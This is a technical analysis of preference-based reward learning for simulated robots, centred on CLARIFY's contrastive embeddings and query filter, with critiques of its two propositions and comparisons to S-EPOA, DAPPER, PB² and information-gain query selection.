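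L(quadrilateral) = −[d(W₁, L₂) + d(W₂, L₁) − d(W₁, W₂) − d(L₁, L₂)],

averaged over pairs of clear queries. Training therefore moves the two winners towards each other, does the same with the two losers, and pushes each winner away from the other query's loser. If we draw the four embeddings as the corners of a quadrilateral, in the order W₁, L₁, L₂, W₂, the formula compares its diagonals with two of its sides. The remaining two sides, which join the winner and loser of the same query, do not appear.

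Suppose the embeddings lie on a line. The first query has its winner at 0.8 and its loser at 0.2, and the second has its winner at 0.6 and its loser at 0.1. The first winner is 0.7 from the second loser, and the second winner is 0.4 from the first loser. The winners are 0.2 apart and the losers 0.1, so the loss is −(0.7 + 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1) = −0.8. If we swap the second query's positions, putting its winner at 0.1 and its loser at 0.6, the loss becomes −(0.2 + 0.1 − 0.7 − 0.4) = +0.8. The swap doesn't change the distance within either query, so the ambiguity loss is the same for both arrangements.

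Mu and colleagues also say that combining queries reduces overfitting by increasing the training data from the order of n to the order of n². For example, 500 clear answers give 124,750 pairs of queries. The pairs make better use of the information in those answers but add no new information, and each mistaken answer appears in 499 pairs.

The loss has a weakness because a preferred segment is only better than the one it was compared with. Suppose one query compares segments with returns of 10 and 8, and another compares segments with returns of 3 and 1. The loss pulls the 10 towards the 3, since both won, and pushes the 8 away from the 3, although 8 is closer to 10 than 3 is. If the embeddings lie on a line at exactly 10, 8, 3 and 1, the loss is −(9 + 5 − 7 − 7) = 0. If instead both winners sit at 10 and both losers at 1, it is −18. Minimising the loss therefore favours the second arrangement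 over the one that matches the returns, even though the second gives a poor segment the same embedding as an excellent one.

### Why it can still work on average

A segment with a return of 10 will win nearly every query it appears in, while a segment with a return of 3 will win a few and lose many. Over many queries, pulls in the right direction should outnumber misleading pulls on the second segment.

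Mu and colleagues tested the loss on a toy problem of this kind. They generated 1,000 points with values spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and gave each point a random two-dimensional embedding. They treated a query as unclear if its two values differed by less than 0.3. They then adjusted the embeddings to reduce the quadrilateral loss, with a penalty to keep their lengths near 1. The embeddings ended up arranged smoothly from high values to low ones, although the loss used only the winners and losers, not the values.

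In this toy problem, a point with value 0.6 clearly beats every point below 0.3 and clearly loses to every point above 0.9. The first range is three times as wide as the second, so the point wins 75% of its clear queries.

| Value of the point | Share of its clear queries that it wins | Net pull towards the winners, relative to a value of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | −0.71 |
| 0.4 | 25% | −0.29 |
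| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 1 |

The last column shows how often the point appears as a winner minus how often it appears as a loser. This pull grows steadily with the point's value, so better points move faster towards the winners' end, which explains the smooth transition. The skips help because they remove the close comparisons that an excellent point would lose.

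Statisticians have a name for the quantity that this training increases, although Mu and colleagues do not mention the connection. If X and Y are random draws from two distributions, and X′ and Y′ are further independent draws from the same two, then the energy distance, as *Neural Generative Distributional Regression* (2026) defines it, satisfies

E² = 2 · mean|X − Y| − mean|X − X′| − mean|Y − Y′|.

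Let X be the embedding of a random winner and Y that of a random loser. When the learner draws its two queries independently, the average quadrilateral loss is −E², where E² is the squared energy distance between X and Y. In one dimension, E² is twice the area under the squared difference between the two cumulative distribution functions, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if winners and losers have the same distribution. Training with this loss therefore makes winners as a group as different as possible from losers as a group. This is a sensible aim, even though many individual quadrilaterals push the embeddings in the wrong direction.

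The connection also shows where training would end if it ran to completion. In the toy problem, the lowest loss within a radius of 1 is −2.8, reached by putting every value above 0.5 at one point and every value below 0.5 at the opposite point. Spreading the points evenly along a line in order of value gives a higher loss of −1.4, so the smooth gradient does not minimise the loss. It probably results from the points moving at different speeds, combined with when training stopped and how the penalty limits their length.

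The argument from averages also assumes that each segment is compared with a representative range of other segments. This holds for the first 50 queries because the learner draws them at random, but it may not hold for later queries, which the learner selects. If it chose mostly pairs of poor and mediocre segments, the mediocre ones would win regularly and the loss would move them towards the excellent ones.

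### Reconstruction and the norm penalty

Both contrastive losses use only segments that someone has compared. A thousand queries cover at most 2,000 segments, but the encoder has to embed every segment that might appear in a later query. The reconstruction loss therefore trains the encoder on all the recordings. A second network, the decoder, predicts the robot's action at one time step from the state at that step and the embedding of the whole segment. The loss is the distance between the predicted action and the recorded one.

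This design comes from the Bi-directional Decision Transformer, a network for imitating a behaviour from very few demonstrations. Its encoder reads a segment both forwards and backwards in time. Since the decoder already sees the state, the embedding is useful only if it adds information about how the robot was behaving. The recordings in these experiments were saved while agents were training, so they mix clumsy and skilled behaviour, and the embedding has to carry some information about which kind a segment shows. It would have little to add if one policy had produced all the recordings and always acted the same way in the same state.

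Without the reconstruction loss, the encoder could memorise the compared segments and scatter the rest. Reconstruction also discourages the collapse described above, because the prediction error rises if segments in which the robot responded differently to the same situation share one embedding. This partly conflicts with the ambiguity loss, which pulls two equally good but different behaviours towards the same point. The loss weights determine the balance, and the ambiguity loss has a weight of 0.1, lower than the other two.

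The norm penalty is meant to control the length of the embeddings. Mu and colleagues say that without it the embeddings may grow without bound or shrink to the origin, and that either can make training fail. They give the penalty as the average of max(‖z‖, 1), where ‖z‖ is the length of the embedding. As written, it would prevent neither problem. Below a length of 1 it is constant, so it does not push a shrinking embedding outwards. Above 1 it rises in proportion to the length, but so do the gains from the other losses. For example, if all winners are at +1 and all losers at −1, the quadrilateral loss is −4 and the weighted penalty is 0.1. At +2 and −2 they are −8 and 0.2, so the total keeps falling as the embeddings grow.

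A penalty on the squared difference between the length and 1 would do what the text describes. The code may include such a penalty, or the reconstruction loss and weight decay (a standard method of keeping network weights small) may limit the growth in practice. The printed loss alone does not explain why training is stable.

### Proposition 5.1: a gap between clear and unclear pairs

Mu and colleagues offer two theoretical results in support of the losses. In Proposition 5.1, they claim that an encoder that minimises the ambiguity loss places the two segments of every clear pair farther apart than those of any unclear pair, by at least a fixed margin δ > 0. If this held, a single distance cut-off would sort every pair correctly. The paper calls this a margin guarantee for "disentangled representations", though it would separate clear queries from unclear ones, not the features of the behaviour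 from one another.

The objections to both propositions below come from working through the definitions and proofs, not from a published critique.

Suppose the simulated labeller skips pairs whose returns differ by less than 50. One segment has a return of 100. In successive versions of a second segment, the robot moves slightly faster, so the return rises smoothly from 149 to 151. The pair is unclear when the second return is 149.99 and clear when it is 150. The proposition assumes a continuous encoder, which gives nearly identical segments nearly identical embeddings, so the distance between the pair's embeddings is almost the same on both sides of the threshold. The two versions can be arbitrarily similar, so there can be no fixed gap between the distances for clear and unclear pairs. The claim is therefore false whenever the segments, and with them the return differences, vary continuously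 across the threshold.

The published proof has several errors. It assumes, for contradiction, that some clear pair is no further apart than some unclear pair. It then moves the clear pair slightly apart and the unclear pair slightly together, which lowers the loss. But this change would lower the loss whatever the two distances were, so the proof doesn't use its assumption. If such a change were always possible, every encoder's loss could be lowered, and the minimiser that the proposition starts with would not exist.

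The proof also requires that the change leave all other embeddings in place. A continuous encoder cannot do that, because the embeddings of nearly identical segments must move together. Finally, the proof gets from "larger" to "larger by a fixed amount" by assuming that the set of unclear pairs is closed, meaning that it contains its boundary. But the labeller skips only pairs whose difference is strictly below the threshold, so the boundary pairs belong to the clear set.

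With a finite number of training queries, the problem at the boundary disappears, because a gap can then separate the smallest clear distance from the largest unclear one. If no segment occurs in more than one query and the encoder can put each embedding anywhere within a radius of 1, the gap is largest when every clear pair is at a distance of 2 and every unclear pair is at 0. But an encoder can achieve this by memorising the answers, and its distances may then be useless for unlabelled pairs, which are the only ones for which the learner needs a prediction.

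If queries share segments, the gap in distance between clear and unclear pairs can vanish even in a finite dataset. In the four-segment example, the arrangement with the lowest loss placed B and C, an unclear pair, 2 apart, the same distance as the clear pairs. The evenly spaced arrangement had a gap, with clear pairs at least 1.33 apart and unclear pairs 0.67 apart, but its loss was higher.

An encoder that maps everything to one point has an ambiguity loss of zero. If such an encoder is among the options, the encoder with the lowest loss has a loss of zero or less, so on the training queries its clear pairs are on average at least as far apart as its unclear ones. A difference in averages can be enough for a method that only aims to raise the share of clear queries, provided the difference carries over to new pairs.

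### Proposition 5.2: a plane between winners and losers

Proposition 5.2 makes a similar claim about the quadrilateral loss. It assumes that the embeddings of preferred segments lie in one convex set (a region without dents or holes) and those of rejected segments in another. The plane halfway between the two groups' means, at right angles to the line joining the means, is a distance η from each. According to the proposition, when the loss is at its minimum, every preferred embedding lies at least η from the plane on one side, and every rejected embedding lies at least η from it on the other.

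But the average of the winners' signed distances from the plane is the signed distance of the winners' mean, which is η. If none of the distances is below η, all of them must equal η. So the claim can hold only if every winner lies exactly η from the plane, and likewise every loser. It fails for the four points used earlier. The winners at 0.8 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.7, the losers at 0.2 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.15, and the halfway point is 0.425. So η is 0.275, but the winner at 0.6 is only 0.175 from the halfway point.

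Those four points do not minimise the loss. The claim would be true at a perfect minimum, with all winners at one point and all losers at the opposite one, but real queries rule that out. A segment with a return of 5 may beat one with a return of 1 and lose to one with a return of 9, so its single embedding would have to be on both sides of the plane. In the toy problem, the same is true of every point with a value between 0.3 and 0.7.

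The proof infers the result from the convexity of the two sets, but points in a convex set can lie closer to the plane than their mean does. The loss in the proof also differs from the one in the main text. It subtracts the distance between the winner and the loser of the same query, whereas the main text subtracts the distances between the two winners and between the two losers. Minimising the proof's loss would push different queries apart and pull the two segments of each query together, which is the opposite of what CLARIFY needs for a clear query.

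For a finite set of embeddings, a separating plane exists whenever the smallest convex region around the winners does not touch the smallest convex region around the losers. This standard geometric result holds however the embeddings were produced. The widest margin on each side is half the distance between the two regions, which is usually less than half the distance between the means. Whether the regions touch depends on the data, and they always do when a segment has both won and lost. The algorithm estimates from past answers how often pairs at each distance were clear, and samples new queries accordingly. It has no filter that removes every pair less than 2η apart, although Mu and colleagues conclude from the proposition that the method does this automatically.

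### What the embedding is used for

The embedding influences the reward model only through the choice of queries. The reward model is a separate network that takes states and actions directly as input, so deleting the encoder after the last query would change neither the rewards nor the policy.

Other methods give the learned representation a more direct role. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, first train two encoders on recordings without rewards. One represents what tends to follow an action, the other represents the states and actions that the agent may reach, and together they estimate how often the agent will visit each of them. A policy trained alongside takes an additional input, a vector z that specifies the task. The human answers are then needed only to find z. With s⁺ and s⁻ for the embeddings of the preferred and the rejected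 segment, the loss for one query is

−log [ exp(z · s⁺) / (exp(z · s⁺) + exp(z · s⁻)) ],

which turns z towards the winners and away from the losers. This is again the Bradley-Terry loss, with z · s in the place of the return. As long as the encoders stay fixed, the loss is convex in z, and z has only a few hundred components, so the search is much easier than fitting a reward network. The vector found this way can lie far from the embeddings of the segments people compared, so Yang and colleagues go on to adjust the encoders and z together on the same loss.

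In their method, an error in the representation directly affects the robot's behaviour. If the encoder places speed and posture along the same direction, no choice of z can reward one without the other. An error in CLARIFY's embedding has a less direct effect. The embedding may place two segments far apart when a person can't rank them, which wastes a question, or place two segments that a person could easily rank so close together that the learner never queries them, which leaves the reward model without that answer.

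## Choosing questions that people can answer

A learner that can ask only 1,000 questions should choose the ones whose answers will be most informative. Many methods choose them by disagreement sampling. They train several reward models on the same answers, starting from different random weights, and ask about the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. If models that fit the same data still differ on a pair, the data presumably don't determine how to rank it. However, people often can't rank these pairs.

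### Why disagreement leads to near-ties

In the S-EPOA paper, Mu and colleagues derive this bias from a simple model of the ensemble. They assume that each reward model's estimate of a segment's return is the true return plus a normally distributed error, with the same spread c for every segment. The predicted difference in return between two segments therefore varies across models around the true difference, Δ. Each model converts its predicted difference into a preference probability with the logistic function, which is steepest at zero and flattens on either side. As a result, the same spread in predicted differences produces more varied probabilities when the segments are nearly tied than when one is clearly better.

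The variance of these probabilities has no exact formula, so Mu and colleagues approximate it:

variance ≈ p(1 − p) · (1 − 1/t), with t = √(1 + πc²/4).

Here p is the average prediction, which is roughly the logistic function of Δ/t. The second factor is the same for all pairs, so the disagreement is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at a tie and about 0.105 at p = 0.88, so the models disagree about 2.4 times as much at a tie. Proposition 1 of the paper states that, in general, disagreement rises steadily as the true difference shrinks.

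An ensemble of just two models shows the effect, and also where the derivation stops applying.

| Pair | Differences predicted by the two models | Probabilities | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.38 and 0.62 | 0.015 |
| Clear pair | 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.82 and 0.92 | 0.003 |
| Clear pair, unfamiliar behaviour | 0 and 4 | 0.50 and 0.98 | 0.058 |

In the first two rows, the models' predicted differences are equally far apart, but the variance for the clear pair is only a fifth of the variance for the near-tie. The approximation gives about two fifths, so it understates the bias when the models nearly agree.

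The derivation assumes that the spread is the same for every pair, which is not true in the third row. Reward models tend to differ more on behaviour unlike anything in their training data, and this can outweigh the flattening of the curve. The derivation also assumes that the models are right on average. Early in training they may not be, and a pair that the ensemble scores as a tie can be easy for a person to judge. Proposition 1 therefore describes a tendency among equally familiar pairs, and this tendency should grow stronger as the reward models improve.

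### CLARIFY's selection rule

CLARIFY counters this tendency by filtering the candidates before it measures disagreement. The filter uses the distance between the two embeddings in each pair, which the contrastive losses train to be large for pairs that people can rank.

The learner draws a batch of candidate pairs from the recordings and groups them into intervals by the distance between their two embeddings. For each interval, it looks up how often past queries at that distance were clear. Mu and colleagues turn this share into a weight by averaging two scores, each scaled to sum to 1 over the intervals. The first score is the share of clear queries minus the share of unclear ones, with negative values set to zero. The second is the ratio of the two shares. The learner then uses rejection sampling, keeping each candidate with a probability proportional to its interval's weight.

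Suppose there are three intervals and 1,000 candidates.

| | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of candidates | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of past queries that were clear | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Clear minus unclear, scaled | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Clear divided by unclear, scaled | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Average weight | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Candidates that survive | 12 | 62 | 200 |
| Share of survivors | 4% | 23% | 73% |

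The counts of pairs that pass the filter assume that the learner keeps every far pair and scales the other probabilities to match. The filter would raise the expected share of clear candidates from 51% to about 81%. The subtraction alone would rule out every near pair, because fewer than half of past near pairs were clear. The ratio gives near pairs a small chance of being kept, so the learner still collects some evidence about short distances.

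The estimates in the second row are less reliable than they look. After the first 50 answers, each of ten intervals would hold about five. If 80% of the queries at some distance are clear, there is a one-in-three chance that all five answers there were clear. The ratio would then divide by zero, so the program needs a safeguard. The encoder has also been trained on these answers. If it has merely memorised them, the far interval will look better than it is, and the filter will not raise the share of clear answers.

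CLARIFY then selects the remaining pairs with the most disagreement, which brings back some of the bias that the filter removed. In the example, about 53 of the 274 pairs that passed the filter are unclear, enough to fill a batch of 50. If this last step favours unclear pairs two to one, the expected share of clear queries drops from 81% to about 67%.

This step is still justified because a pair that everyone can rank may be one that the reward model already ranks correctly. If the model gives the winner a probability of 0.95, the gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted difference has a magnitude of only 0.05. Mu and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that always chose the distance at which past queries were most often clear, and the resulting policies were worse. They suggest that the queries were too similar to one another. This is plausible because the greatest distances probably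 belong mostly to pairs of one excellent and one terrible segment. After a few dozen of those, the reward model still has to learn to tell a good segment from a very good one, which the policy needs once it is competent.

### Producing behaviour that is easier to compare

An online learner can produce more varied behaviour instead of filtering recordings, and then it may not need an embedding to find clear questions.

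S-EPOA does this with skills. Before anyone answers a question, the robot practises without a reward for 500,000 to a million steps. Its policy takes an extra input, a vector of ten numbers that specifies the skill, and earns an artificial reward for reaching states that are typical of the current skill but rare overall. Different vectors come to produce different movements. A small network then predicts the learned return of a whole trajectory from the skill vector alone, and the learner scores each candidate pair by

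(1 + difference in predicted return between the two skills) × (1 + disagreement),

with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Two clips of equally good skills score 2 at most, even if the reward models disagree as much as possible. A pair with a skill difference of 0.6 and a disagreement of 0.42 scores 2.27 and goes first.

Mu and colleagues counted how many of the selected queries their simulated labeller could rank.

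| Task | Disagreement sampling | S-EPOA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 32.7% | 48.4% |
| Walker, running | 24.5% | 46.5% |
| Quadruped, walking | 35.7% | 38.0% |
| Quadruped, running | 25.5% | 28.6% |

The improvement is large for the two-legged robots and small for the four-legged ones, and on every task the labeller could still rank fewer than half of the pairs. The test also suits the method, because this labeller answers at random when two whole trajectories have similar returns, and S-EPOA looks for skills whose whole trajectories have different returns. In a test with human labellers, who were again the authors, answers to S-EPOA's queries agreed with the true return more often than answers to three rival methods' queries. Each method had three runs of only 20 answers each.

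S-EPOA's policies earned higher returns than competing methods in most environments, but its robots had also practised far more. PEBBLE, a widely used method based on disagreement sampling, had 9,000 steps of unrewarded practice. When Mu and colleagues tested the two parts of S-EPOA separately on the quadruped running task, the skill practice improved results significantly under either selection rule, and the new selection rule added a further gain.

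Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) argue in *DAPPER* that clear queries are scarce because each new policy usually starts from the previous one, so its behaviour and the resulting clips stay similar. DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch after every update of the reward model and asks people to compare it with earlier policies. A second network, the discriminator, learns from past "can't decide" answers to predict whether a person could rank two policies. Its prediction makes up 60% of the new policy's reward, which encourages behaviour that people can rank against earlier policies. The learned preference reward makes up the other 40%.

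Two behaviours can look different without giving a person any reason to prefer one, as when one robot walks 8 cm too low and another walks 8 cm too high. Kadokawa and colleagues tried a version that maximised only the difference between policies. It also found enough answerable queries, but the extra exploration slowed its convergence to the target.

The simulated labeller's threshold came from a test in which five people compared 105 pairs of clips of a four-legged robot, shown next to a reference video of the ideal body height and tilt. When both clips were about equally far from the ideal, people chose "can't decide" about 60% of the time. When they chose a clip, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty. This is more encouraging than CLARIFY's tests with its own authors as labellers, although the reference video makes the judgement easier.

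The simulated experiments used three thresholds from the range that these people showed. At the highest threshold, DAPPER needed the fewest queries. A version without the discriminator's reward needed more than three times as many, and the standard method, which compares clips from one policy, had not reached the target after 2,000 queries. The discriminator also influences which earlier policy the learner picks for comparison, but the printed formula makes this influence very small. It weights each policy by exp(αD), where D is the discriminator's prediction and α is 0.001. If D is a probability, the weights differ by at most 0.1%, so the choice is almost random. Larger values of α produced more answerable queries but slower learning, because the learner kept picking the same easily ranked policies. CLARIFY's simpler rule seems to have failed for much the same reason.

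Kadokawa and colleagues also replaced the labeller with OpenAI's GPT-5, which compared frames from the videos. The errors in these labels came from GPT-5 itself rather than from a formula the experimenters chose. With DAPPER, GPT-5 left 24% of queries undecided and got 85% of the rest right. With the standard method, it left 47% undecided and got 62% of the rest right. Only the policy trained with DAPPER reached the target.

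*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) trains three agents at the same time using one shared reward model. One, the anchor, only maximises the learned reward. The other two also get a bonus for visiting states that reveal which agent is acting, as long as their predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's. People then compare clips from different agents.

The reason for the bonus also matters for disagreement sampling. As a control, Driss and colleagues dropped the bonus and gave each agent its own reward model from an ensemble. If the models had represented the remaining uncertainty well, the agents should have behaved differently. But the models came out very similar, the agents' paths overlapped, and the control performed much like QPA, a method with a single agent and a single reward model. An ensemble with so little variety may miss uncertainty that the data leave open, and disagreement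 sampling would then miss it too.

In one test, the simulated labeller answered at random on pairs whose returns differed by less than 10%. On a two-legged walking task, PB² reached a return of about 750 under this condition, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. Results with very few queries were mixed. In a two-dimensional navigation task, PB² scored −211 after four queries, compared with −406 for QPA, but QPA was slightly ahead after ten. In a maze, PB² had the lowest average of five methods after eight queries and the highest after twenty. Each of these averages covers five runs, whose results varied widely.

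PB² keeps the agents' predicted returns within 10% of the anchor's or better, but does not directly target clear queries. If the reward model were accurate, many comparisons between agents would be close. They become clear when the reward model is wrong about one of the agents, which is also when an answer is most useful.

Tests with a labeller that can rank every pair help separate the benefit of clear queries from that of varied behaviour. In these tests, S-EPOA still learned faster than its rivals and DAPPER still beat the standard method, so some of their advantage must come from variety or, in S-EPOA's case, from the extra practice. PB² and QPA performed about equally with a perfect labeller, but the gap between them grew as close comparisons became unreliable. Clearer queries would explain this, though varied data might also make the reward model more tolerant of wrong labels.

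### Subtracting the expected noise

Before asking a question, a learner can also estimate how much of the uncertainty about the answer is its own and how much is the person's. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast it should move, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely at first. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would split the possibilities in half, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

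Their method keeps a collection of candidate rewards, each of which predicts how the person would answer. It asks the question with the highest information gain:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a probability of 0.5 and 0 for a certain answer. The first term is high when the learner cannot predict the answer. The second is high when the person would be unsure even if the learner knew the reward, so subtracting it penalises questions that are hard to answer.

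Bıyık and colleagues compare this with volume removal, a popular rule meant to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible. When each question has two options, the rule selects the pair with the largest p(1 − p), where p is the average prediction. The table assumes two equally plausible rewards.

| Question | Predictions of the two rewards | Volume removal, p(1 − p) | Information gain in bits | Variance of the predictions |
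|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical clips | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy and informative | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Easy but uninformative | 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

Volume removal gives the first two questions the same score. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question showing the same clip twice always gets the best possible score under this rule. They conclude that the rule works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck before it finds such a question.

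The last column is the quantity that disagreement sampling maximises, and it ranks the questions in the same order as information gain. The variance equals p(1 − p) for the average prediction minus the average of p(1 − p) over the individual predictions, which is the same subtraction that information gain makes with a different measure of uncertainty. Disagreement sampling still tends to choose near-ties because the models in the ensemble are wrong about them in different directions. One model gives the first clip a probability of 0.62 and the other gives it 0.38, when the person is actually undecided. Information gain computed from the same ensemble would have the same problem. Bıyık and colleagues have an easier task because their reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, so they can sample plausible weights directly instead of relying on a handful of neural networks.

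In simulations of four tasks, information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal, whether or not the simulated person could answer "about equal". It also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random questions. Avoiding hard questions is therefore fairly easy, but it is difficult to do so while still asking informative ones.

In the user studies, 15 people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated ball-tossing robot, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from either method, mixed at random. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulated settings, they also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The participants did not know which method had produced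 a question, so this is stronger evidence than the tests in which authors labelled their own queries. However, the improvement is over volume removal, and Bıyık and colleagues did not compare information gain with ensemble disagreement.

The method depends on an accurate model of how people answer. If the model underestimates how easily a person sees small differences, the learner will avoid useful questions. If it overestimates this, the learner will ask questions that are too unclear to answer. CLARIFY and DAPPER don't assume such a model in advance. They learn which pairs people can rank from the comparisons people refuse to make.

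### The cost of preferring distant pairs

A pair can be easy to rank because the winner is better in every way. Suppose the return is the sum of six features that vary independently and to the same extent. Among pairs whose returns differ by 6, the average difference is 1 on each feature. A rule that favours large differences in return will therefore mostly select confounded comparisons, in which all six features differ. Such pairs are even more common if good recordings tend to be good on every feature, as with the fast and upright walkers discussed earlier.

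CLARIFY's filter doesn't guard against this, because it uses only distance and past clarity. Information gain does. If two candidate rewards weight speed and posture differently but both predict 0.88 for a pair, the pair's information gain is zero, however easily people can rank it. CLARIFY's last step should help in the same way, because reward models that rely on different features will make different predictions for pairs in which those features conflict. But this requires an ensemble whose members have learned different explanations, and the control experiment by Driss and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they do.

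Bıyık and colleagues also allow each question to have a cost, which the learner subtracts from the information gain. The learner stops asking when no question's information gain exceeds its cost. One cost they tried in simulation is a constant minus the gap between the two clips' largest and second-largest feature differences. This favours pairs that differ mainly in one feature. Answers to such pairs are easier to interpret but can be harder to give. In the example with six features, a pair that differs by 1 on a single feature has a return difference of 1, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will pick the better clip 73% of the time. If all six features differ by 1, it predicts 99.8%.

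## What CLARIFY's experiments show

CLARIFY's filter should raise the share of queries that people can answer, but it could also fill the query budget with easy pairs that do little to improve the reward model. Mu and colleagues therefore need to show better policies as well as clearer queries. They tested the method on nine simulated tasks. Seven are robot-arm tasks from Metaworld: closing a box, turning a dial, opening a drawer, pulling a handle sideways, hammering a nail, inserting a peg into a hole from the side, and sweeping an object into a target area. The other two, from the DeepMind Control Suite, are running with Cheetah and walking with Walker, both two-legged robots.

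### Data, budget and rival methods

The recordings come from Choi and colleagues (2024), who introduced LiRE. Many earlier studies used a collection called D4RL, on which a policy can score well even if its reward is wrong, because offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour and that behaviour is already good. Scores on D4RL therefore can't show whether better questions produced a better reward model.

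The learner can make up to 1,000 queries on each arm task, 500 on Cheetah and 200 on Walker. The simulated labeller skips near-ties and answers everything else correctly. CLARIFY and the competing methods that fit a reward model then train a policy with the same offline algorithm, implicit Q-learning, for 200,000 steps. Each result averages the last five policies from each of six runs with different random seeds. Mu and colleagues also ran the algorithm on the true reward as a reference.

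CLARIFY has five rivals:

- MR fits a plain network that scores one time step at a time.
- Preference Transformer (PT) lets the score of a step depend on earlier steps.
- OPPO has no reward model and optimises the policy directly in a learned embedding space.
- LiRE arranges the answers into ranked lists, which yield additional comparisons.
- OPRL, which Shin, Dragan and Brown published in 2023, uses disagreement sampling.

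OPRL is the most informative of these because it is in effect CLARIFY without the encoder and the filter. Its reward models have the same structure as CLARIFY's, and both methods finish by picking the pairs with the most disagreement.

The comparison with LiRE is less fair. LiRE normally labels a near-tie ½ and ½, but in these experiments Mu and colleagues discarded those queries for every reward model. The labeller skips a pair only when the two returns are close, so the half labels would have been accurate. CLARIFY's encoder still learns from the skipped pairs, while LiRE does not.

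Mu and colleagues also extended the recordings for three tasks, from 800,000 to 900,000 steps for the box, from 100,000 to 250,000 for the handle, and from 100,000 to 150,000 for sweeping. Each dataset holds the first part of an agent's training, so a longer one includes more skilled behaviour. They explain that every method might otherwise have failed with a labeller that skips. All the methods got the same data, so the ranking is still fair, but the results give little evidence of how CLARIFY performs with poor recordings.

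### Success rates and returns

The table shows results at ε = 0.5, with success rates (%) for the arm tasks and returns for the last two tasks.

| Task | True reward | CLARIFY | OPRL | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-close | 94.9 ± 1.4 | 29.4 ± 16.3 | 8.3 ± 3.2 | 3.6 ± 0.7 |
| Dial-turn | 76.5 ± 1.7 | 77.5 ± 7.4 | 57.3 ± 25.0 | 46.2 ± 6.8 |
| Drawer-open | 98.6 ± 0.5 | 83.5 ± 7.4 | 72.7 ± 2.9 | 63.5 ± 10.4 |
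| Handle-pull-side | 99.3 ± 0.6 | 95.0 ± 1.2 | 83.9 ± 8.0 | 52.1 ± 33.6 |
| Hammer | 72.0 ± 2.4 | 26.8 ± 11.3 | 14.8 ± 5.3 | 16.2 ± 13.4 |
| Peg-insert-side | 88.4 ± 1.3 | 24.3 ± 6.7 | 22.0 ± 4.6 | 21.6 ± 4.0 |
| Sweep-into | 79.4 ± 1.9 | 68.0 ± 7.1 | 61.0 ± 7.5 | 57.5 ± 2.7 |
| Cheetah-run | 607 ± 8 | 617 ± 14 | 532 ± 49 | 554 ± 43 |
| Walker-walk | 830 ± 20 | 796 ± 13 | 646 ± 51 | 789 ± 29 |

CLARIFY has the highest mean on all nine tasks. At ε = 0.7, it has the highest mean on all but peg-insert-side, where it scores 23.0, slightly behind OPRL (23.8) and LiRE (23.4).

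Some of these leads are small enough to be noise. If the printed spreads are standard deviations across the six runs, CLARIFY's lead over its best rival exceeds three standard errors on box-close, drawer-open and cheetah-run. The lead is about two standard errors on dial-turn and handle-pull-side, where the best rival is PT with 89.8, and smaller on the other four tasks. On walker-walk, CLARIFY is far ahead of OPRL but only 7 points ahead of LiRE, even though LiRE ran without its ties. The spreads are only a rough guide, because CLARIFY's mean of 77.50 on dial-turn has a spread of 7.37 in the main results and 3.01 in the ablations, the experiments that remove or replace one part of the method.

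The performance gap between learned rewards and the true reward varies much more across tasks than the gap between methods does. CLARIFY does as well as training on the true reward on dial-turn and cheetah-run, but falls short by 45 to 66 percentage points on box-close, hammer and peg-insert-side. Avoiding unclear queries therefore solves only a small part of what makes those three rewards hard to learn.

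Raising ε to 0.7 makes the labeller skip more pairs, which should hurt OPRL more than CLARIFY. On drawer-open, OPRL fell from 72.7 to 46.5, while CLARIFY fell only from 83.5 to 78.6. On hammer, OPRL fell from 14.8 to 5.0 while CLARIFY rose slightly. The other seven tasks do not show this pattern. On box-close, for example, CLARIFY lost 12 points while OPRL lost one.

### Clear queries and usable labels

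On four tasks, Mu and colleagues counted how many of each method's queries the simulated labeller answered at ε = 0.5.

| Task | CLARIFY | MR | PT | OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial-turn | 76.3% | 47.0% | 43.9% | 31.7% |
| Hammer | 62.7% | 50.3% | 49.3% | 12.7% |
| Sweep-into | 68.7% | 36.7% | 31.7% | 25.6% |
| Walker-walk | 46.9% | 36.3% | 37.9% | 15.6% |

MR and PT have no selection rule of their own, so their shares are probably close to what random queries would give. OPRL's shares are lower on every task, as expected if disagreement sampling favours near-ties. CLARIFY's filter more than offsets this drop.

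These shares complicate the comparison of policies. In CLARIFY's algorithm, skipped queries appear to count towards the budget, so 1,000 queries on dial-turn gave its reward model about 763 usable labels and OPRL's about 317. On hammer the figures are 627 and 127. If skipping a query takes a person as long as answering it, giving each method the same number of queries is the right way to compare labelling effort. But this comparison doesn't show that each of CLARIFY's labels is more useful, because its policies may be better only because its reward model had more labels. None of the experiments holds the number of usable labels fixed.

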